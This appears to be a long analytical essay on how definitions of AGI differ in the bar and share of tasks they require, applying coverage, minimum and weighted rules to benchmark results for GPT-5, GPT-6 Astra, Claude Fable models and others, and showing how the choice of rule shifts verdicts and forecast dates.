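None of these wordings comes with a number. The shares below are ordinary-English readings, applied to GPT-5's ten domains.

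| Wording | Used by | Share it could mean | GPT-5's score at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "most" | OpenAI | anything above 50% | 40 at six domains, 0 at ten |
| "nearly all" | Hinton | 90% to 99% | 30 or 0 |
| "virtually all" | AI Futures | 95% or more | 0 |
| "pretty much any" | Hassabis in 2024 | 95% or more | 0 |
| "a wide range" | Google DeepMind | no particular share | none |

"Most" is the hardest to define. In a vote it means 51%. But Todd takes OpenAI's definition to require that "for almost any job, you'd prefer to hire an AI over a human", which is much closer to 95%. Morris and colleagues also write "most" and then say they expect the figure to be very high. So two people can agree on the definition and still differ by forty percentage points on what would satisfy it.

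A system that can handle 300 kinds of task covers "a wide range" whether there are 400 kinds or 14,000, so the phrase doesn't specify a share of tasks. "Many" is even looser. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only the family based on task performance could support the claim. Definitions based on human psychology or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

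The quantifier alone doesn't show how strict these definitions are, because the bar varies too. Hinton's bar is people in general, and the AI Futures bar is the top experts. The imaginary system described earlier has percentiles of 95, 93, 91, 60 and 20, and another might score 55 in all five domains. Only the uneven system reaches the 90th percentile in most domains, and only the even one reaches the 50th in all of them. So neither "most domains at expert level" nor "nearly all domains at median level" is stricter than the other.

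Todd concedes that the line where a system becomes general enough for the name is ultimately arbitrary, but he thinks the human level is a natural place to draw it. He argues that an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one able to do almost everything a person can do could act on its own and would be more like an addition to the workforce.

Whether human performance can set the required share of tasks as well as the bar depends on whether the comparison is with one person or with a group. Suppose the bar is the human median and there are ten abilities, each pair with a correlation of 0.5. By the ranking argument used for the minimum rule, the number of abilities on which a randomly chosen person beats the median is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, with an average of five. About 3 people in 11 beat the median on at least eight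 abilities, and 2 in 11 on at least nine. If "human-level" means as broad as a typical individual, the matching share at a median bar is therefore about half. Fewer than one person in five would meet a required share of 90%.

That makes "most", meaning a bare majority, easier to defend than it first looks. The usual argument for a much higher share is that a system should match all the different people an employer could hire. That is a good argument, but it applies to replacing a workforce rather than matching a single mind.

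### Tasks by number, by hours and by value

The percentage of tasks an AI system can do also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a job has ten tasks that fill a 40-hour week. An AI system can do seven of them, which take 14 hours in total, and the other three take 26. If an hour of the seven tasks is worth $30 and an hour of the other three is worth $60, the system covers 70% of the tasks, 35% of the hours and 21% of the value. Under a rule that requires more than half, it passes if every task counts equally and fails if tasks are weighted by hours or value.

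A count of skills can also understate how much of everyday use a system covers. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, suggest that a system which masters 20% of skills could handle nearly 80% of typical situations. They base this on the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a small part of the causes often produces most of the effects, and offer no measurements of skills to support it. If they are right, the system's score would depend heavily on whether the count is of skills or of typical situations.

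Reweighting can change the result for GPT-5 too. At a bar of 50, it passes five of the ten domains, which is not a majority. Under Reynolds's illustrative weights, those five domains (knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and hearing) make up 60% of the total, so GPT-5 would have a majority.

OpenAI's wording is the best-known appeal to economic value. Morris and colleagues see merit in this approach, because economic value gives evaluators a possible measure and doesn't depend on how a system works inside. But they note that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no clear price, although they may contribute indirectly to book sales or the careers of chief executives. Legal or social barriers might also keep a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. Measuring the money it earned would then understate its ability, so they prefer to grade what a system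 could do.

If AI made translation almost free, translation would probably become a smaller part of what people pay for, so the share of economic value that AI systems cover could fall even as the systems improved. Fixing the weights at their values in a base year, as statisticians do for many price indices, would prevent that. Evaluators also need to decide whether to count work that people value because a person does it. Todd leaves such tasks out.

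The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of weights. Todd interprets OpenAI's definition as a count of jobs, and a job is a bundle of tasks. If a job has 20 essential tasks and a system can do each with a probability of 95%, independently, it can do the whole job only about 36% of the time. A system could cover 95% of tasks and still be a poor substitute for most employees. Counting whole jobs is better for forecasting replacement, while counting tasks is better for estimating how much of your own work you can hand over.

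### Degrees of breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the split between narrow and general because, as they write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that forecasts of a system's impact need to take the degree into account. They propose this scale:

| Level | Breadth | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | no ability in any domain | |
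| G.1 | one specific task | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | several domains that use different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | the majority of human cognitive domains | |
| G.5 | every human cognitive task in every domain | |

"Levels of AGI" classes both a program that plays one board game and a car that drives in city traffic as narrow, though the car has to manage routes, obstacles, traffic law and passengers' comfort. The distinction between specialised and general-purpose systems matters for regulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect a specialised system to cause trouble mostly within its own field, where sector rules may be enough, and a general-purpose one to carry risks from one sector into another.

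To reach G.3, a system must pass enough domains, and those domains must draw on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity. At a bar of 80, GPT-5 passes knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but a strict evaluator could say that these are all school subjects and keep it at G.2.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale doesn't set a bar. A system "masters" its tasks at the lower levels and "operates successfully" at the higher ones, but neither term is tied to a percentile. With a bar of 40, GPT-4 passes four domains and GPT-5 passes eight, which puts them at G.3 and G.4. With a bar of 50, they pass two and five, and both are at G.3. Morris and colleagues give a bar but not the share of tasks that must clear it. An evaluator could combine their bar with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rough shares to get something close to a complete coverage rule.

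The levels also cover uneven ranges. On a list of a hundred domains, G.3 would cover any system that clears the bar in two to fifty of them, so a system could improve a great deal without changing level. That may be why ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a grade, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on separate scales for autonomy, effect on the world and complexity of goals, and don't merge these with generality into one level. At the top of the scale, G.5 is the minimum rule over all human tasks, and no person would meet it.

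Zhang and colleagues keep the percentile levels and add a column, "Broad", between narrow and general. It covers a "diverse and complex set of tasks across multiple domains". Systems in this column start to earn a name, specialised generalist, at the Expert level, and they progress in stages that combine a high bar on some tasks with a lower one on the rest:

- An emerging specialised generalist reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain and is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of others.
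- A competent one has mastered about 20% of typical tasks and is at least at the median of skilled adults across a broad spectrum.
- An expert one handles about 90% of tasks at the 90th percentile and is between the 50th and 90th percentiles in general.

Expert AGI comes after these, in the general column. The double bar is better than a single one because it gives credit for excellence in some areas without allowing very poor performance in others. GPT-5's scores aren't percentiles, but treating them as percentiles shows how the rule works. GPT-5 scores at least 90 in three of ten domains, more than the 20% that the competent stage requires, but below 50 in five, so it would pass the first half of the test and fail the second.

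The boundary between the last two stages is unclear, however. A system that handles 90% of tasks at the 90th percentile already meets a rule that Morris and colleagues mention as a possible test for Expert AGI. Whether it counts as broad or general would depend on the other 10% of tasks, which nobody has described.

### Compulsory domains

Under a plain coverage rule, it doesn't matter which domains a system fails. If the required share is 80%, GPT-5 passes at a bar of 40 despite failing in two domains, speed and memory storage. Most people would consider the memory failure far more serious. Evaluators can account for this by making some domains compulsory and giving the system the lower of its coverage score and its worst score in a compulsory domain. Making memory storage compulsory lowers GPT-5's score from 40 to 0, its score in that domain. Making reasoning compulsory leaves the score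 at 40, because GPT-5 scores 70 in reasoning.

Learning new skills is the most popular candidate for a compulsory ability. Morris and colleagues call it essential to generality because developers can't prepare a system in advance for every possible use. They also stress knowing when to ask for help and understanding what users think, but for safety reasons, since a system needs both to behave as people intend. They add that an AI acting as a collaborator, an expert or an independent agent may need strong abilities of this kind to work well. That suggests two lists, with learning required for the label "general" and the other abilities required before a system works without supervision.

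The case for learning is strong because learning affects how long other failures last. If a system can pick up a missing skill in a week, a failure on that task is temporary. Otherwise it lasts until the developer trains a new version. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* goes further and rejects the Levels of AGI definition as infeasible, arguing that no system with finite resources could perform so broadly by direct competence. It favours definitions based on learning because they have a natural measure, how fast a system adapts to a new task. This seems too strong as an objection to counting tasks, since a system can reach a 90% share and still fail many of them, but it does support testing learning separately.

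*The Relativity of AGI* requires a system to satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, adapting to a task after limited practice, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, and coping with small changes in a task. Many of the conditions are coverage rules with their own bar and tolerated share of failures, so the definition as a whole is a minimum rule built from coverage rules. The objections to minimum rules therefore apply to it, since a system can fail the whole definition because of a narrow weakness or a noisy test on any one condition.

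A short list of compulsory tasks can also be too easy to pass. Morris and colleagues discuss five that Gary Marcus proposed. Two of them test whether a system can understand a film and a novel. In the other three, it has to cook in any kitchen it is put in, produce 10,000 lines of code without a single bug, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. The cooking task requires a robot, which most definitions of AGI don't. They write that failing some of the five may show that a system isn't an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing them all shows that it is. Compulsory domains work better when they are added to a coverage rule than when they replace it.

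### Cliffs at the bar

Because only passes count, a developer can improve the result most easily by working on the domains just below the bar. With a bar of 50, adding 10 points each to GPT-5's working memory, memory retrieval and vision would raise its passes from five to eight. Adding all 30 points to memory storage instead would add no passes, although a system that remembered some of last week's work might be much more useful than one with slightly better vision.

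The rule also hides how badly a system does on the tasks it fails and which combination of strengths it has. That combination can matter for safety, since Morris and colleagues warn that acquiring strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous.

A coverage rule also has advantages. It uses only whether each score clears the bar, so converting percentiles to z-scores can't change the result, as long as the evaluator converts the bar too. For Gemini 3 Pro, averaging the z-scores gave Expert and averaging the percentiles gave Competent, but a coverage rule gives the same level on both scales. It also doesn't need a floor for zeros, and clipping very high scores doesn't affect the result if the limit is above the bar.

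Requiring a share of tasks to clear the bar is also less sensitive to noise than taking the minimum. A system that can answer 55% of all possible questions in each of ten domains, tested on 100 questions per domain against a bar of 50%, fails the minimum rule about three times in four. If only 80% of the domains must clear the bar, it passes about 86% of the time, because two unlucky results no longer fail it.

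Evaluators could remove the cliffs by trying every bar from 0 to 100 and averaging the share of domains that a system clears at each one, but this gives the ordinary mean again. A domain with a score of 40 clears every bar up to 40 and none above it, so it counts as 40 in the average, and GPT-5's total comes to 57. A perfect score in mathematics can then offset a failure in memory, which is the problem that led evaluators to reject averages. To prevent this, they have to keep a firm bar and accept its cliffs.

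### A share of which tasks?

Calculating the percentage of tasks a system passes requires a complete list of the tasks people can do, and nobody has one. Morris and colleagues consider it impossible to write such a list for a sufficiently general intelligence, so they propose a benchmark that keeps growing. Adding tasks can change the percentage even when the system stays the same. Suppose a system passes 95 tasks out of 100, and testers looking for weaknesses add ten that it fails. Its share drops to 86%, below a 90% requirement. A company could also raise its product's share by adding ten tasks the product does well.

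*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open at least three choices: which people, which tasks, and what access and effort each side gets. *The Relativity of AGI* argues more formally that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the mix of tasks. A system that passes one task and fails another counts as general if the mix contains only the first task, but not if it contains only the second.

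The paper then overstates its proof by claiming that arbitrarily small changes to the mix can overturn a verdict. The proof gives extra weight to a task that the system fails, and it guarantees a failing grade only when the extra weight is larger than the tolerated share of failures. Moving 3% of the weight can't change any system's pass rate by more than three points, so a system that passes 95% of the mix under a 90% rule can't fail unless more than five points of weight move. GPT-5 has no such margin under an 80% share and a bar of 40. It passes exactly 80%, so it would fail if speed got slightly more weight. The margin by which a system passes is worth publishing along with the verdict.

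If evaluators can agree where tasks should come from, such as records of what a firm's staff do all day, they can estimate the share a system passes from a random sample instead of a complete list. A system that passes 270 of 300 randomly chosen tasks has an estimated pass rate of 90%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. Evaluators can't estimate a system's minimum performance this way, because a random sample can easily miss the worst task. Even if the system passed all 300, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about one task in a hundred.

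In a related argument for coverage, the paper points out that one cleverly chosen new task can reduce the minimum to zero, however long the list is. Under a coverage rule, one new failure in a list of a hundred lowers the score by about one percentage point.

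## Which current models count as general

The calculations so far use GPT-4 and GPT-5 because no newer model has a full profile. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed AGI Scores only for those two models. Google DeepMind's published profiles are hypothetical, and no one else is known to have published a complete profile comparing a 2026 model's scores with people's.

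So nobody can place a 2026 model on the Levels of AGI scale, which requires knowing a model's percentile among skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Nobody knows whether the newest models would still score zero for memory storage either, and that score decides GPT-5's result under the stricter rules.

OpenAI published some related evidence in *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for the model it launched in September 2026. According to the page, Astra can keep notes during long sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and can search earlier parts of a session. It also scored 100% and 96.3% on two tests of finding the right one of eight similar items in a very long text. But in all of these cases the model still has access to the material, so the results don't show whether it would remember a rule that a user explained days earlier in a different session. The dispute about tools also applies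 to the notes, since Hendrycks and colleagues would probably treat them as a workaround and Burnell's team would count them as part of the system.

The evidence on hallucination, where GPT-5 got no marks, is similarly partial. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. That is a big improvement, but a strict grader might still give Astra no marks.

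### Fourteen tests and four models

The best available substitute for a profile is a developer's table of benchmark results. OpenAI's table compares Astra with five other models but has many gaps. Astra and three Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5) all have scores on fourteen benchmarks, not counting tests where a lower score is better and an index that averages other tests. The last four rows show the rules applied to these fourteen results.

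| Test | What it involves | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | office workflows | 41.4 | 31.4 | 26.9 | 17.4 |
| BenchCAD | computer-aided design | 95.9 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 67.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line tasks | 57.9 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 44.5 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | software engineering | 74.1 | 67.4 | 73.7 | 69.9 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | code fit to merge into a real project | 64.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
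| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | the same | 53.3 | 50.9 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | scientific computing | 64.6 | 52.6 | 30.0 | 21.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 97.6 | 87.8 | 73.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert academic questions | 57.2 | 65.0 | 63.6 | 63.8 |
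| HealthBench Professional | questions from medical practice | 63.4 | 58.1 | 56.4 | 60.9 |
| ExploitGym | turning software flaws into working attacks | 42.4 | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | visual puzzles | 95.0 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 89.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | easier visual puzzles | 98.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
| **Mean** | | 71.6 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
| **Minimum** | | 41.4 | 30.4 | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| **Tests at 50 or above** | | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
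| **Tests at 80 or above** | | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

These scores are shares of the marks on each test, not human percentiles. The table has no column for people, so 41.4 on office workflows could be better or worse than a typical office worker would manage. A bar of 50 here is therefore only half marks, and clearing it doesn't make a model Competent in the DeepMind sense. With that caveat, here is what each rule gives if "general" means reaching 50:

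| Rule | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| An average of at least 50 | all four |
| At least 50 on more than half of the tests | all four |
| At least 50 on 80% of the tests | Astra and Fable 5.1 |
| At least 50 on 90% of the tests | none |
| At least 50 on every test | none |

Fable 5.1 narrowly passes the 80% rule. It scored 50.9 on FrontierCode Main, and with one point less it would have passed only 11 of 14 tests, or 79%.

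The choice of rule affects which models pass much more than how they rank. Astra is first on both the mean and the minimum, followed by Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Grouping the tests under OpenAI's six headings and averaging the groups gives the same order, with scores of 69, 62, 59 and 58. The order is stable because Astra has the highest score on ten of the fourteen tests and ties for the highest on another.

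The order of the models changes at some bars. Fable 5 has the lowest mean and the lowest minimum, but it scores 60 or more on nine tests, as many as Astra and one more than the other two. At a bar of 65, Fable 5.1 passes seven tests and Astra six. Fable 5.1 scored exactly 65.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra had the lowest score of the four. Astra also missed the bar by less than a point on two other tests.

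Which tests count also depends on which models are in the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol has no score for Humanity's Last Exam with tools, so including that model would mean dropping the only test Astra clearly loses. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 would then grow from 5.2 points to 6.2.

The top model changes with the average used. OpenAI's table also reports version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Astra scores lowest of the four models at 61.2, behind Fable 5 (62.1), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5.1 (65.7). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* notes that Artificial Analysis runs every test in the index under one neutral set-up. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, which uses a newer version of the index, puts Astra ahead of Opus 5 by 53 to 51. All of these are averages, so the reversals come from the choice of tests, their weights and how the testers ran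 them.

OpenAI's table gives each model's best score at any effort setting (how long the model may think before answering), so one column can combine results from several settings. The company also tested Astra on ExploitGym without its production safeguards. The public version refuses to write exploits, so a customer who ran that test would probably see a score near zero. Under the minimum rule, this safety measure would put Astra at the bottom of the scale.

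### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The table leaves out ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark people quote most often when they argue about Astra, because neither Fable model has a score for it. The test consists of 135 unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. A model has to experiment, infer the rules and the goal, and carry what it learns from one level to the next. This makes it one of the few tests that come close to measuring the ability to learn new skills, which is the most popular candidate for a compulsory domain.

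The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which operates ARC-AGI-3, ran Astra with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

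| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly matters. On the Standard harness, lowering effort from max to medium reduces the score by 24 points and raises the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $48,000, because the model takes more actions to solve each game.

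Opus 5 scored 30.2% on this test, so the test can be added as a fifteenth for both Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5's mean drops to 60.6, while Astra's becomes 71.0 with the Standard result and 73.4 with the adapter. The 37-point difference between Astra's two results on the most disputed test of the year therefore changes its mean by 2.5 points. With either result, Astra's minimum stays at 41.4 and it clears 50 on 13 of the 15 tests.

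The choice of harness would matter far more if ARC-AGI-3 were compulsory. With a bar of 80, Astra would fail on one harness and pass on the other, whatever its other scores. The medium setting would also lower Astra's minimum to 38.6, which is below every score in its column.

The right figure depends on what the level is for. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports complaints that rival developers can't use the adapter, which is a good reason to rank models by the Standard result. But someone who buys Astra through OpenAI's interface gets something closer to the adapter version. OpenAI says that its harness changes two settings to match real-world use and doesn't target the benchmark. Evaluators who grade whole products, as Burnell's team prefers, can legitimately use Astra's score of 99.9 if they also test every rival in its own best set-up.

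Unlike the other benchmarks in this section, ARC-AGI-3 compares models directly with people. According to ARC Prize, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Under a coverage rule with the bar at the human median, Astra would pass at any required share up to 96%. But the benchmark covers only one kind of task, and the people were testers of the games, not a sample of skilled adults. The human score of 100% is also a group result, since *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes each environment as one that at least two people have solved without special training.

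The same analysis shows how quickly the lowest score in a profile can change. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the test and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, so a minimum rule that included the test would have put both models at the bottom. Opus 4.7 tended to fail by settling on a wrong theory of the game and pursuing it confidently, while GPT-5.5 more often described the right idea but didn't act on it.

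### Releases since September

Three stronger models appeared in the autumn. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Their developers report different tests, or new versions of old ones, so nobody can extend the fourteen-test table to them.

The coverage by Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* yields three tests with scores for Fable 5.2, Carbon and the September version of Astra:

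| | Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 42.8 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 69.9 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| AutomationBench | 51.4 | 53.9 | 41.4 |
| **Mean** | 56.8 | 52.1 | 49.9 |
| **Minimum** | 49.1 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

Carbon has a higher mean than Astra. Its minimum is lower, but only by 0.3 points, and the testers ran Carbon at medium effort on FrontierCode while running Fable 5.2 at a much higher setting. All three tests also involve coding or office software, so they provide very little evidence about generality. Robotics is a better test of breadth. On RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8%. Adding that one test to Astra's fourteen would lower its minimum from 41.4 to 29.8.

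Fable 5.2 could become the only model here to satisfy a 90% rule. Fable 5.1 failed two of the fourteen tests at a bar of 50, AutomationBench and ExploitGym. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 on AutomationBench, so if it did no worse than Fable 5.1 on the other thirteen tests, it would pass 13 out of 14, or 93%. The remaining failure would be on ExploitGym, which tests hacking, an ability that Anthropic deliberately restricts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable.

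A profile should describe one system, but this makes it easy to pool the two models by accident. Franzen correctly reports that "one of the two new Claude models" leads on 13 of 15 score lines in Anthropic's launch table, but no single product that a customer can use leads on all 13.

The latest comparisons are hard to use for other reasons. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 68.1% on Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, but OpenAI's table lists 64.6%. (Using the higher figure would raise Astra's fourteen-test mean by a quarter of a point.) IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments. But Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which a fallback model had replaced Fable. A newer model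 is also not necessarily better at everything. In *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter on AI, Zvi judged Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

The most prominent claims that current models are general give no rule for deciding this. At the press briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an association of researchers in the field, points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

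Brockman, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said that it no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be unkind, but test scores can't disprove a claim of AGI that sets neither a performance threshold nor the share of tasks on which a model must meet it.

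OpenAI does have a written definition of AGI that a model could fail to meet. Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, sets Brockman's remark beside the "most economically valuable work" standard in the company's charter. Showing that Astra meets this standard would require comparing it with professionals across a broad sample of jobs. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026). In November the company said that GPT-6.2 Astra had gained 6.2 points over an earlier model on a successor to that test, but that gain doesn't show how either model compares with people.

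Chen, Belkin and colleagues make a much clearer academic case that current models count as general, because they in effect require a model to do well in enough domains without setting a minimum for each one. The fourteen-test table supports their case to the extent that all four models score above half marks on a clear majority of tests, but it doesn't cover the domains where GPT-5 was weakest.

Ethan Mollick's essay *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, falls between the two camps. Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, defines AGI as an AI that matches "most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do on a computer. This definition specifies how well the AI must perform and on what share of tasks, and it explicitly excludes physical work and dealing with other people. He gave Fable 5.2 a variety of tasks. From a single prompt, it turned a small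 USB keyboard into a games console with six playable games. Asked to start a business, it compared 22 ideas, chose a newsletter about upcoming public building projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues.

He judges the model "almost" general because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Read literally, his definition requires a model to meet the standard on only most tasks, so gaps elsewhere shouldn't count against it. He counts them anyway, which suggests he also requires a minimum level of performance, at least within each task.

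### Claims that it has not

Todd, writing in early 2026, accepted that models were superhuman at some cognitive tasks but did not count them as general because they were "still worse than almost all humans at others". He listed managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who are trying to cheat them, and learning from experience over more than about a week. He doesn't say that one such failure is enough to rule a model out. The four definitions he lists range from doing "a wide range" of tasks to matching people across ten capabilities, but he describes a true AGI as able to do almost everything a person can, so his own rule looks like a coverage rule that requires a high share of tasks. Google DeepMind also did not count models as general in the 2025 revision of its Levels of AGI paper, which kept the systems of the time at Emerging,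 but the revision is older than every model in this section's tables.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for AI, is unusual in having published a numerical threshold. According to AGI Society, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus referred to this test when he answered Huang. The threshold is 80%, the same share of tests that Astra and Fable 5.1 pass in the fourteen-test table, but Marcus and Brundage's tasks are much broader than those in a developer's release notes.

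Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still puts AGI a few years off. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) reports that the problems he identified include continual learning, memory, reasoning errors and inconsistency. He doesn't dispute that the models are broad, but he says developers must fix these weaknesses first. In practice this is a minimum rule, and it fits his requirement that AGI have all the cognitive capabilities of humans.

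ARC Prize, whose benchmark produced Astra's most striking result, also declines to call the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any" skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. "Any" makes this a minimum rule over skills, with the speed of learning as the score. Saturating one test can't meet this definition, as the organisers have said. According to Live Science, their reason is that the closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

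### Disagreements about facts and about rules

Some of these disagreements are about what the systems can do, which test results can settle. Todd writes that models often fail at simple web navigation. Astra has since scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, so that claim looks out of date. His point about long tasks is harder to judge. Hindustan Times relays Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself or other agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder. Eight days is well beyond a couple of days, but this is the developer's own report, and keeping track of a software project with all its files on disk is easier than dealing with a builder who stops answering the phone.

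The most important open question is whether a 2026 model can learn something in one session and use it weeks later. Evaluators could test this with Reynolds's proposed measure of durable learning. If a model did well, that would remove one of Hassabis's objections and one of Todd's.

Everyone accepts that Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, so the disputes about harnesses and notes are about the rules for what counts as part of the system. Todd's essay answers this question for his own definition of AGI. Some people say that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right software, and Todd replies that if nobody has built that software yet, we don't yet have AGI. By the same logic, software that does exist should count, so he ought to accept the 99.9% score.

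Chen's group and Hassabis disagree only about the rule. Given the same profile, with excellent mathematics and no lasting memory, Chen's group would call it general because no person is good at everything, while Hassabis would say that an essential part is missing. Better tests can't resolve this disagreement, which would end only if scores rose until no domain was weak. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes this point with an earlier case. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

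Under OpenAI's charter, Brockman's claim is a factual one about work and wages that nobody has yet tested, but under his own description of AGI as a spiritual concept, evidence couldn't test it. He also has an interest in the answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a criterion is less fit to serve as a public standard when its author profits from the verdict, just as a safety standard would be if the regulated company had written it, though this doesn't make the criterion false. The same caution applies to the fourteen tests in this section's main table, since OpenAI chose which results to publish.

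## How the rule changes forecast dates

People who disagree about which models count as general will disagree about when general AI will arrive, even if they expect the same technical progress. The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone show how much their forecast dates can differ.

### Straight lines through two profiles

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. This illustration assumes that every score keeps changing at its average pace over those months. It is not a forecast, because two models can't establish a trend and there is no reason to expect progress to follow a straight line.

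The mean rose from 27 to 57, or about 12 points a year. At that pace, it would reach 80 in June 2027 and 100 in early 2029. Hendrycks and colleagues would call a system AGI at a score of 100.

The separate domains look very different:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 80 | 90 | already there |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | already there |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | already there |
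| Reasoning | 0 | 70 | December 2025 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 | May 2026 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 | January 2028 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | June 2030 |
| Memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | never |
| Speed | 30 | 30 | never |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 | never |

With a bar of 80, a coverage rule gives a date of May 2026 if it requires five domains, January 2028 if it requires six and June 2030 if it requires seven. If it requires eight, the level is never reached, which is also the result under the minimum rule. All of these forecasts assume the same progress.

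The line for the mean also depends on impossible scores. It reaches 80 in June 2027 with mathematics at 146 out of 100, reading and writing at 131, reasoning at 124 and hearing at 106. If each domain stops at 100, the mean that month is 69. It then rises slowly until late 2032, when working memory reaches 100, and stays at 77 because seven domains are at 100 and the other three never change.

### Combining first or extrapolating first

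A forecaster can combine each profile into one number and extend the line through those numbers, or extend a line for each domain and then combine the results. For an ordinary mean without a ceiling, the order makes no difference, because the average of ten straight lines is a straight line. With ceilings, the order matters, because someone who knows only the totals, 27 and 57, can't tell that two domains already have full marks and can't raise the total further.

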